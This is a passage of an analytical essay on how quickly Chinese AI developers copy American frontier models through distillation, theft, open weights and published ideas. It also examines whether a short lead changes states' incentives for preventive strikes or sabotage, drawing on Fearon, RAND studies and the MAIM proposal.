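A follower can use every channel at once and needs only one to work. In Commey's model, the wait for each channel to succeed is random, with a constant chance of success at any moment. If channel j succeeds at an average rate of λⱼ times a year, the rates add up, and the average wait for the first success is 1/(λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years. Four channels that would each take two years on average alone would together take an average of six months. Removing one channel raises that average only to eight months.

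The formula probably exaggerates how easily one channel can replace another, because it assumes that the channels are independent and that each delivers the whole capability. Channels often work in sequence, as when one company distils a model, a second downloads the result, and both rely on published methods. The steps in such a sequence add to the wait instead of shortening it.

| Channel | What passes | What the follower still needs | Time | Cost to the follower | Evidence |
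|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Selected skills of models that the public can use | Reinforcement learning, and computing power to train and run the student | Weeks to collect data, then further training | A few million dollars for data | Strong that it is common, weak on how much it contributes |
| Theft of weights | The complete model, possibly an unreleased one | Chips to run it, and the know-how for the next model | None once the weights are out | Up to $1 billion for a top-priority state operation, by RAND's 2024 scale | The LLaMA leak, but no public case of a state taking frontier weights |
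| Theft of methods | Designs, plans and training techniques | A full training run and the chips for it | Months or longer | Often one insider | The Ding conviction and the break-in at OpenAI's forum |
| Open weights | The complete model, usually a follower's | Chips to run it | Hours | Nothing for the weights | Strong, with R1 and Kimi K2.5 as examples |
| Published ideas | Methods, and proof that something is possible | Experiments, a training run and the chips for both | About four to seven months in two known cases | Mostly computing power for experiments | Good for reasoning models and AlphaFold 2 |

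## Can a leader stop the spread?

A short lead is hardly worth fighting over if rivals soon copy whatever the leader builds. But that holds only while capabilities continue to spread as they have so far, and leaders have some influence over the spread. They can make their models harder to distil, better protect their weights and methods, limit rivals' chip supply, or keep their best models to themselves. American companies and the American government did several of these things in 2026, and by late November there were signs that Chinese developers had begun to slow down as a result.

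### Safeguards against distillation

A company that sells access to a model can hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, check who its customers are, and close accounts whose requests look like data collection. For most of 2026 these measures don't seem to have stopped determined rivals. In February Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. By September the figure had passed 23 million, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Better detection may explain some of the increase.

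The first evidence that safeguards against distillation were working came in a Reuters story on 26 November, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was running late. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

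All the information about delays comes from insiders, as Cornelißen points out in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), and Reuters did not name them. Two people said that GLM-5.5 was behind schedule, but only one linked this to safeguards. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released as a stopgap on 23 November. Such a large increase could easily cause delays for ordinary engineering reasons, and insiders may prefer to blame American restrictions. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, so safeguards can account for a delay of about a month at most.

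According to Constantin, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. So a company gains little by protecting its own model while a competitor sells access to one that is nearly as good. The switch may not have hurt Moonshot much, since the strongest model is often not the best one to distill. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) proposes more information sharing among American developers and a law to make clear that such distillation is illegal.

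### The November rule on overseas computing

Until November, American export law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in other countries. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers.

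On 15 November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced a rule to close this route, effective four days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them.

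This is very little by frontier standards. Running at a typical 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to train DeepSeek's R1, which is nearly two years old.

The rule also requires licenses for shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Data centers that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. The rule therefore can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, and most of the rule's effects are still forecasts. One of Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which depends on rented chips, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least twelve if it loses all overseas computing. That would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027.

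A longer interval between releases need not lengthen the lag by the same amount. K3 was about five months behind the frontier when it came out in July. If Moonshot released K4 six months late, unchanged from the model it would otherwise have released in January, K4 would be about eleven months behind at release. The lag would be shorter if Moonshot used the extra time to improve the model. China's overall lag depends on its best developer, which may not be Moonshot.

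Moonshot may not lose its access entirely, either. Constantin writes that it is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also applies in Europe, so Moonshot would have to use licensed operators or stay under the limit there. The only measured effect so far is commercial. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis count $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

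### Security

Neither safeguards against distillation nor chip rules prevent a spy from copying a model's weights. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, says American companies are far from having security that could withstand a foreign state. Parrack (2026) reaches the same view in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can distil or steal most of it overnight.

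The government has done less here than on chips, where export rules now limit how many a Chinese company can rent. The November rule even abolished the separate export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025. This probably changed little in practice, because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework the classification belonged to.

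Better security is also the hardest countermeasure to evaluate, because outsiders usually won't know when an intelligence service has tried and failed to steal a model. They can see whether Chinese models stop improving after American companies block distillation.

### Not releasing the model

Keeping a model private prevents spread through distillation and open release, because outsiders can neither query the model nor download its weights. It does not stop a thief from breaking into the company's network or an employee from taking ideas to a new job. If rivals hear about the model, they also learn that the capability is possible.

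Anthropic came close to withholding a model in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Chinese developers did not match the model's hacking ability over the following months, and Kimi K3 was still well short in July. This is consistent with withholding being effective, but Mythos was such a large jump that followers may have needed this long anyway. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5, which had comparable hacking skills, within weeks. As with safeguards, one company can't stop the spread by withholding its model if competitors release similar ones.

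Governments can force a developer to withdraw a model after its release, but that may come too late to stop rivals from distilling it. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July, Fable 5 had already been out for three days. Rivals could not collect new answers while the models were offline, but they could still use any they already had. Three days would be enough for nearly two million exchanges at the rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's operators. Such a measure is also hard to sustain because it cuts off every ordinary customer.

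Companies may soon voluntarily hold back more models. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Parrack also mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled in September. The motive in these cases was safety, but holding a model back also limits rivals' ability to distill it.

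Companies have the most reason to keep a model private when it is unusually dangerous or unusually good at AI research, which is also when a lead would be worth the most. This is a serious problem for the argument that diffusion, the spread of capabilities to rivals, makes a lead worthless. A follower could lose the ability to distil just as the leader starts using its private model to build the next one. Ideas might also spread more slowly if AI systems make more of the discoveries and fewer researchers carry them to other companies. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models proprietary, which would reduce diffusion through open weights, but Moonshot announced two months later that it would publish K3's weights.

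From 2023 to mid-2026, American companies sold access to nearly everything they built within a few months of finishing it. The lags measured in that period may therefore be a poor guide to a time when companies keep their strongest models private. Some of a private model's abilities would still spread, because developers commonly use their strongest model to help train the ones they sell, but that takes time.

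Theft would then be the main fast route left, and a rival that had lost the other routes would have more reason to try it. The AI Futures Project warns that with today's security, China might get superhuman AI right after American companies do. A follower that has to steal gets everything at once or nothing, rather than catching up gradually as it would by distilling. Its lag could therefore be close to zero or well over a year, and neither government could be sure which.

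### What does not spread

Copying information costs almost nothing, but each chip has to be manufactured. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* explains that the best chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which relies on equipment made by the United States and its allies. In the group's "AI 2027" scenario, China steals American weights and secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has too little computing power. The scenario is speculative, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

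Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this a better source of advantage than a few months' lead in models. The ratio between one leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart is smaller, about 3.5 to 1. That counterpart is presumably a large company such as Alibaba or ByteDance, since Epoch AI found a far larger gap between Anthropic and the Chinese start-ups.

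A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers. But 3.5 times the computing power makes research less than 3.5 times faster, because some experiments must wait for the results of others, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. A simple model makes research speed proportional to Cᵅ, where C is computing power and α is a number between 0 and 1. Parrack's estimate of about 1.9 times faster research corresponds to an α of about one half, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. At that rate, and with equally capable AI on both sides, the American laboratory would do in a year what its rival does in almost two.

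The rest of the advantage comes from running AI systems after training them. With nine times China's computing power, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers of similar quality. Parrack adds that the ratio could reach 17 to 1. If China has 1 unit of computing power and puts half into research, it has 0.5 left for everything else. The United States could match that research with 0.5 of its 9 units and have 8.5 left. This assumes only one American laboratory matches China's research. If three did so separately, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

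### Could the computing advantage shrink?

China's government could make its companies pool their chips while American companies went on competing. On the nine-to-one estimate, the pooled project would have more computing power than the largest American laboratory only if that laboratory held less than a ninth of the American total. A laboratory with a quarter of the total would have 2.25 times as much computing power as the pooled project. Pooling would also be awkward, since the chips are of different types and in different places, and it would leave China with few chips for running AI elsewhere in its economy.

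The export controls could also fail, and to some extent already have. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips, more than a thousand times the new limit for an overseas data center. In one case, according to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

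The table shows how much faster the American laboratory's research would be in each case, using Parrack's ratios and three values of α. The middle column is closest to his own estimate.

| Case | Computing edge | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate per laboratory | 3.5 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times |
| China pools its chips, and the largest American laboratory has a quarter of the US total | 2.25 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
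| Controls fail, and Chinese laboratories double their computing power | 1.75 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

The American laboratory is ahead in every case, but sometimes not by much.

Efficiency gains are a stronger objection. Developers with few chips have a good reason to get more out of them, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the computing power. Anthropic answers that better algorithms multiply computing power rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which again favors whoever has the most chips. That answer is fair for algorithms each side develops itself, but weaker for distillation, which Epoch AI thinks reduces the computing power a developer needs severalfold. A threefold saving would cancel most of a 3.5-fold edge in training, though not the advantage in running the finished models. Stopping distillation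 would therefore make the computing advantage worth more, and chip controls in turn make distillation harder, because it takes computing power.

The other way around the export controls is to use Chinese chips. Z.ai has already switched on part of a data center that uses them. But Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls, so it has reason to choose a low figure.

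If Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, Nvidia alone outproduces it 25 to 1. The gap between the two countries is only about nine to one, so much of China's computing power probably comes from elsewhere, such as other Chinese manufacturers, older legal purchases, smuggling and rented chips. American policy can affect smuggling and rentals, so in the near term China's position depends more on enforcement than on how fast Huawei improves.

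### How large would the gap be without copying?

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that measured lags are a poor guide to how Chinese developers would do on their own, because the lags reflect everything those developers get from the United States. They ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. To answer this, they separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States. The American sources include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning researchers, training environments bought from American suppliers, and the help Chinese researchers get from American models. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is relatively easy to fix.

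The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies halted development, because it would have no better models to distil or new algorithms to copy. China could still copy the existing American models, so catching up would take longer than a year if that copying stopped too.

If the leader halts with a lead of L months, the follower needs L/h months to catch up, where h is the follower's speed without the leader's help, as a fraction of the leader's full speed. If closing a lead of four to eight months takes a year, h is between one third and two thirds. Parrack's figures, based on computing power alone, give an h of about 0.53 and a wait of 7.5 to 15 months. The two estimates agree well, but both are rough and come from people who favor slowing down.

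If h is about one half, American companies could work at half speed without losing their lead, as long as the copying stopped. At full speed, the lead would grow by about half a month every month, so a six-month lead would reach about 18 months after two years. Anthropic suggests a similar lead, of 12 to 24 months, if the United States cuts off both distillation and illicit access to chips.

This would also mean that about half of China's recent pace has come from American help, since the lag has not been growing. Lambert and Beren would surely think that too much for distillation alone, but that half would also include published ideas and American chips, which are harder to cut off. Nobody has yet observed h directly. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should give a first indication, because Z.ai and Moonshot will have finished them with less to copy and, in Moonshot's case, probably with fewer chips.

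## Does a short lead remove the reason for a preventive strike?

If the United States stops others from copying its AI, its lead will grow, and China's government will have more reason to consider attacking American AI projects before China falls further behind. Whether a lead of a few months is worth starting a war over depends less on how long it lasts than on what the leading country can do before it ends.

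### Why states attack before they weaken

War is costly, so two governments that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes one way this can fail. A state whose rival is growing stronger expects the rival to demand more later. The rival can promise not to, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war this way even when both sides have accurate information about each other.

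Suppose two states share something worth 10 a year for ten years. In a war the winner takes everything that remains, and fighting costs each side 5. One state has a 70% chance of winning today, so attacking is worth 0.7 × 100 − 5 = 65 to it. Next year its chance will drop to 40% and stay there. The most the rival can offer this year is all 10. From next year, the rival could get 0.6 × 90 − 5 = 49 by fighting, so it won't accept less. That leaves the declining state at most 41 of the remaining 90, or 51 in total, which is less than the 65 it expects from attacking now. Both sides would prefer a permanent 70–30 split to a war, but the rival has no way to commit to one.

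If the state's chance of winning fell by only three points a year, it wouldn't need to attack. By waiting a year, it could collect 10 and still fight with a 67% chance of winning, which is worth 10 + 0.67 × 90 − 5 = 65.3. The same holds in every later year.

A temporary drop can also lead to a preventive strike. Suppose the state's chance falls to 40% for one year and then returns to 70%. Fighting in that year is worth 49 to the rival, while peace is worth at most 39, because the first state will be strong again afterwards. So the rival would attack that year, and the first state, foreseeing this, attacks today. A brief advantage is as dangerous as a lasting one if its holder can use it to win something permanent. If the rival's losses from war exceeded 15, it would not attack, and nuclear weapons make the losses in a war between great powers very large.

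Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe apply this kind of reasoning to new weapons in *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012). In their model, when only one side has the weapon, war is more likely if the other side will probably get it too and this would cause a large, lasting shift in power. When neither side has it, war is more likely if one side has a much better chance of getting it than the other. Two rivals who are a few months apart and both expect to succeed are fairly safe by this standard, unless the first few months are decisive.

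### RAND's four variables

The theory says little about AI until someone fills in the size and speed of the shift. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did this at RAND for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from the paper's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

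- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power;
- how well different kinds of preventive attack would work;
- how much they would cost;
- how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, including one in which the rival makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

The risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. A state that expects to catch up within months does not expect that advantage to last. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

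Clark thinks the risk also depends on how quickly AI spreads into a country's economy and armed forces. He calls this diffusion, but "adoption" is more accurate, because the country already has the technology and is learning to use it. Slow adoption gives a follower more time to catch up before the leader becomes much more powerful. A follower that can copy a model in six months has little to fear from a leader that needs three years to put that model to military use.

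### What would a strike have to gain?

A simple inequality puts these variables together from the point of view of the state that is behind. Let v be the monthly cost of being behind, L the lag in months, q the chance that the leader's advantage becomes permanent, and D the loss if it does. A strike prevents a share s of the expected harm and costs C, which includes the risk of retaliation. The strike pays if

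s(vL + qD) > C.

RAND's fourth variable affects v and D, since a state that trusted its rival would expect to lose little by falling behind.

The table uses invented values to show how the inequality works. Here v is 1 and D is 1,000, so permanent inferiority is a thousand times as bad as a month of being behind.

| Case | s | C | Benefit at q = 1% | Benefit at q = 10% | Benefit at q = 30% | Strike pays if q is above |
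|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lag | 0.5 | 100 | 8 | 53 | 153 | 19.4% |
| Eighteen-month lag | 0.5 | 100 | 14 | 59 | 159 | 18.2% |
| Six-month lag, copies survive elsewhere | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 21 | 61 | 49.4% |
| Six-month lag, cheap covert sabotage | 0.1 | 10 | 1.6 | 10.6 | 30.6 | 9.4% |

With a six-month lag and a 1% chance of permanent inferiority (q), a strike that costs 100 brings a benefit of 8. If q is 30%, the benefit is 153, which exceeds the cost. Tripling the lag hardly changes either result, because one percentage point of q adds as much to the benefit as ten months of lag. If q were zero, the lag would have to exceed 200 months, or nearly 17 years, before a strike was worthwhile.

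Being behind for a few months is therefore not worth a war. But almost all of the possible benefit of a strike comes from q, which depends mainly on whether AI that speeds up AI research can turn a brief lead into a lasting one. Measuring the lag more precisely doesn't help much in estimating q.

The size of D matters too. If permanent inferiority were only a hundred times as bad as being a month behind, the strike in the first row would not be worthwhile even at q = 100%. Fearon argued for a fairly small D in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He expects nuclear-armed states to remain extremely hard to conquer or coerce, so he sees less reason for extreme measures to stop a rival from reaching AGI first.

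### How diffusion changes the strike itself

Diffusion makes a strike less effective, because copies of the target's models and methods may survive elsewhere. In the table, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the required q from about 19% to 49%. An attacker would also have to stop several companies, since the leading American ones are only weeks apart. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either China or the United States could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

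Surviving copies of a model don't replace destroyed chips, however. A company with backups of its weights in ten countries would still lose months or years of research if an attack destroyed most of its computing power. Diffusion therefore protects the leader better against attacks on its models than against attacks on its data centers.

A follower that struck the leader would also damage a source of its own progress. If about half of China's recent pace has come from American help, as the estimates in the previous section imply, halting American research would slow Chinese research too. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to put it to better use. They would then see a strike as counterproductive and make stealing the results of American research a priority.

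A short lead makes small attacks more useful. If China is six months behind, sabotage that delays the American companies by six months lets it catch up. The same sabotage would achieve little against a five-year lead. China might also be able to cause a six-month delay without missiles. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts cyberattacks on training runs at the mild end of China's options, followed by covert sabotage such as paying American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. Assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear attacks on infrastructure are further up the scale.

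Sabotage that has little downside for the attacker can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. In the last row of the table, it prevents only a tenth of the harm but becomes worthwhile once q passes 9.4%, about half the level that a full strike requires. Mueller notes that good defenses deter an attacker only if trying has some downside, and some ways of attacking AI have very little. The threat of retaliation is also weaker against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Short leads are therefore a much better argument against bombing data centers than against quietly corrupting a training run.

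A short lead reassures only states that can catch up. Russia has no AI companies near the frontier, so the short lag between the United States and China does little to reassure it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia might still get capable models from China's open releases, but only while Chinese companies keep publishing them.

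### The leader's own reason to strike

Burdette and Demelash found that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This is a problem for the view that diffusion keeps the peace. A leader has more reason to use its advantage the sooner it expects to lose it. If it expects its rival to catch up in six months, it is in the same position as the rival with one good year in the earlier example.

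The paper's abstract doesn't explain the ranking, but at least two reasons are plausible. A state that already has AGI knows how powerful it is, whereas a follower has to guess. The leader may also have new weapons or hacking tools that make an attack easier and more likely to succeed.

The leader's benefit from a strike is roughly the number of months of monopoly it adds times the value of each month. If the strike costs 100 and delays the follower by a year, the monopoly has to be worth more than 8.3 a month for the benefit to exceed the cost. That is more than eight times the monthly cost of being behind used in the table. The lead that American companies held in 2026 is very unlikely to be worth that much to Washington, but a monopoly on AI that caused explosive growth could be.

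Diffusion gives the leader a motive to strike but also makes a strike less effective. Destroying Moonshot's offices would not have removed Kimi K3 from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. To keep a monopoly by force, a leader would have to find every copy, including any stolen by a foreign intelligence service, or destroy enough of its rival's chips that the copies were of little use.

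### What leaders believe

Governments will decide whether to strike based on their own estimates of L, q and D, which could be badly wrong. Mueller argues that decision-makers' beliefs about how close AGI is, and what happens when a rival reaches it, matter more for deterrence than the truth about either. According to the table, a government that believes q is 30% will strike even if q is really 1%.

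A set of RAND exercises gives some evidence that this belief affects people's choices. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the American president in a simulated national security meeting. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announced that it had crossed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support.

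Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They more seriously considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI had given its developer a durable advantage, which essentially means estimating q.

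The exercises are only modest evidence of how real leaders would act. Participants brought their own beliefs, so people who are already hawkish may be more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage. "More aggressive" also covers many measures short of a strike, and an exercise has no real casualties.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds people in every strategically important area. If China did expect this, he puts the chance at 60% that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. Together these give a 42% chance of such attacks. This isn't directly comparable with RAND's low probability of war, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and sabotage as well as military strikes. He lists confidence in catching up quickly among the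 reasons China might hold back.

Mazarr, writing in early 2026, saw little sign that either government was thinking in these terms. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and did not think a moment of severe disadvantage was approaching. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, and expects leaders to notice this and stay calm. But beliefs can change within a few months, possibly for bad reasons. AI companies attract investment by describing their technology as world-changing, and Mueller points out that the American government has a much smaller voice on the subject than they do. He advises a government that is ahead not to oversell what AGI can do.

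Secrecy makes these judgments harder. A rival can test a released model to see roughly how far behind it is, but it has to rely on spies and rumors to judge models that stay inside the companies. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, considers a long period of ambiguity before AGI more dangerous than AGI itself, because states are likely to misjudge each other's abilities. Miles Brundage replies in effect that a fast race makes everyone cut corners on safety. They could both be right, since slower research doesn't have to mean more secrecy.

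### Protecting a lead or letting it leak

A leader that prevents rivals from copying its technology extends its lead, but gives its main rival more reason to fear that the lead will become permanent. Allowing copying eases that fear, but it strengthens the rival and may also arm others. In Mueller's more general account of this conflict, a state cannot both protect itself as well as possible and reassure others by staying vulnerable, and sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while making the rival better at attacking.

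The export rules and safeguards against distillation described earlier are on the protective side of this choice. If they lengthened the American lead from six months to eighteen, the benefit of a strike shown in the table would rise by only 6. The larger danger is that China would see them as evidence that the United States wanted a permanent advantage and was likely to get one. A rise of 12 percentage points in China's estimate of q would add 60 to that benefit. The effect of any single export rule on this estimate is hard to judge, and China's government may already assume the worst about American intentions.

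Delaney observes that if China can steal model weights even while American AI is rapidly improving itself, the United States may never gain a large lead, and China has no need to strike. He adds, however, that China's shortage of chips could leave it uncompetitive even with the same models. He lists not pursuing SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, as an option for people who want the two countries to restrain each other. Rivals could then see more of what American companies were doing, and could interfere through cyberattacks rather than missiles.

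The best-known proposal for building a stable system on such vulnerability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MAIM, each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems close to dominating everyone else. The paper also calls for nonproliferation, but this is aimed at terrorists and other rogue actors, not at making leads more durable. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against hardening AI projects to keep out a superpower. They consider it implausible that companies could succeed, and expect that trying would raise the risk of escalation.

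This is consistent in principle but hard to do. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, so capabilities that leak from an American laboratory to a Chinese one may reach terrorists within months. The United States would need China's cooperation in keeping models closed to stop capabilities from spreading beyond China. China might well agree to this for models that could help someone build a biological weapon, since it would be a target too.

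Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who are critics of MAIM, doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage in AI when the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the current lag doesn't settle the matter, because a country that fully automated its AI research might expand it so much that it soon left its rivals far behind. They added that a state can't base its security on the hope that the companies planning to do this are wrong.

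That reply shows that a short lag doesn't make q small, but not that q is large. A government that struck whenever it couldn't rule out disaster would be ignoring the harm from striking, which could itself be a disaster.

The reply also depends on how quickly automated research would reach superintelligence. If it took many years, the follower could keep copying and would never fall far behind. If it took days, as another critic, David Abecassis, thinks possible, a strike would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall between months and years. A strike makes the most sense in the lower part of that range, where the follower has time to notice and respond but not to catch up.

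It isn't clear when a state should launch a preventive strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* also argues that the proposal lacks some of the conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as the activity to deter. They defend some ambiguity about the exact line, since nobody knows precisely how large a cyberattack would provoke American retaliation and rivals have still avoided testing that threshold. But a cyberattack on the power grid is visible when it happens, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually, inside a company. An outside government might notice the change months late, or believe it has happened months before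 it does.

### Making a strike less attractive

A leader could try to reassure its rivals instead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Such a promise faces Powell's problem. Reputation or money may do little to hold a country to its word once it has become far more powerful, and the next government may have different aims. States protect their reputations because they expect to deal with each other again, but a permanently dominant state would no longer need to protect its own.

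A short lead makes an American promise of restraint easier to believe. If China expects to catch up within a year, the restraint has to last only that long, and the United States still has to live with a strong China afterwards. The length of the lead also affects whether the two countries can deter sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but if the countries play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Countries that expect to be rivals for decades can threaten to punish sabotage later, but that threat is little use to a country that expects to be permanently defeated next year.

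Partial reassurance can also be enough. As Patell and Guest point out, a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone decisive power, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. If Chinese leaders gave each of these a 50% chance and treated them as independent, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%. In the table, that is too low to justify a full strike but high enough to justify sabotage with little downside. If they were persuaded that the chance of the United States abusing its power was only 25%, the combined chance would fall to about 6%, and neither would be worthwhile.

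Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they don't trust each other enough to rely on promises alone, so he also proposes better intelligence on rival projects, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad preparation for AI-related attacks and accidents. He considers MAIM a reversal of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could get away with striking first. His plan fits a world in which AI advances gradually and q stays small. The pledge would be most needed, and hardest to keep, if one country seemed about to gain a permanent lead.

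*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that relies less on trust. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The aim is to survive a rival's breakthrough or attack with good options left, whichever country is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

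Spreading computing across many well-protected sites lowers s in the inequality for an attacker, who would then gain less from striking the United States. Countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons lower D for the United States, because a Chinese lead would do it less harm, and this weakens the American case for striking China. Both effects hold even if nobody knows q. Rideout also largely avoids alarming the rival because, as Mueller notes, many resilience measures pose little or no threat to other countries.

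Hardening data centers doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a country whose data centers can survive an attack can also finish a bid for dominance without interruption. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening combined with a refusal to negotiate as confirmation of hostile intent. How alarming the hardening looks probably depends on what else the country is doing. Spare power supplies and backup sites are easier to explain than a secret underground data center built while the government refuses to negotiate.

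Rideout is also expensive, and most of the cost comes before any attack. Duplicate facilities and tighter security use money and engineers that could otherwise go into the next model. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist these costs if they aren't convinced of the danger. A company whose nearest competitor is only weeks behind will probably not volunteer to be the first to adopt these measures.

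## Does a short lead make sprinting pointless, or the race more intense?

A government that decides against a strike can still sprint, putting speed ahead of safety to finish before its rival. The more of the winner's technology the loser soon gets, the less anyone gains by being first. This leakage effect can make sprinting look pointless too, but a short lead also has a closeness effect that encourages it. When two developers are nearly level, a little extra effort can decide which finishes first, so both have more reason to make it.

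A standard contest model, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, shows how the two effects combine. Two rivals spend effort to win a prize. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, except that the stronger rival's effort counts k times as much. If winning is worth V more than losing, each side spends V × k/(1 + k)² in equilibrium.

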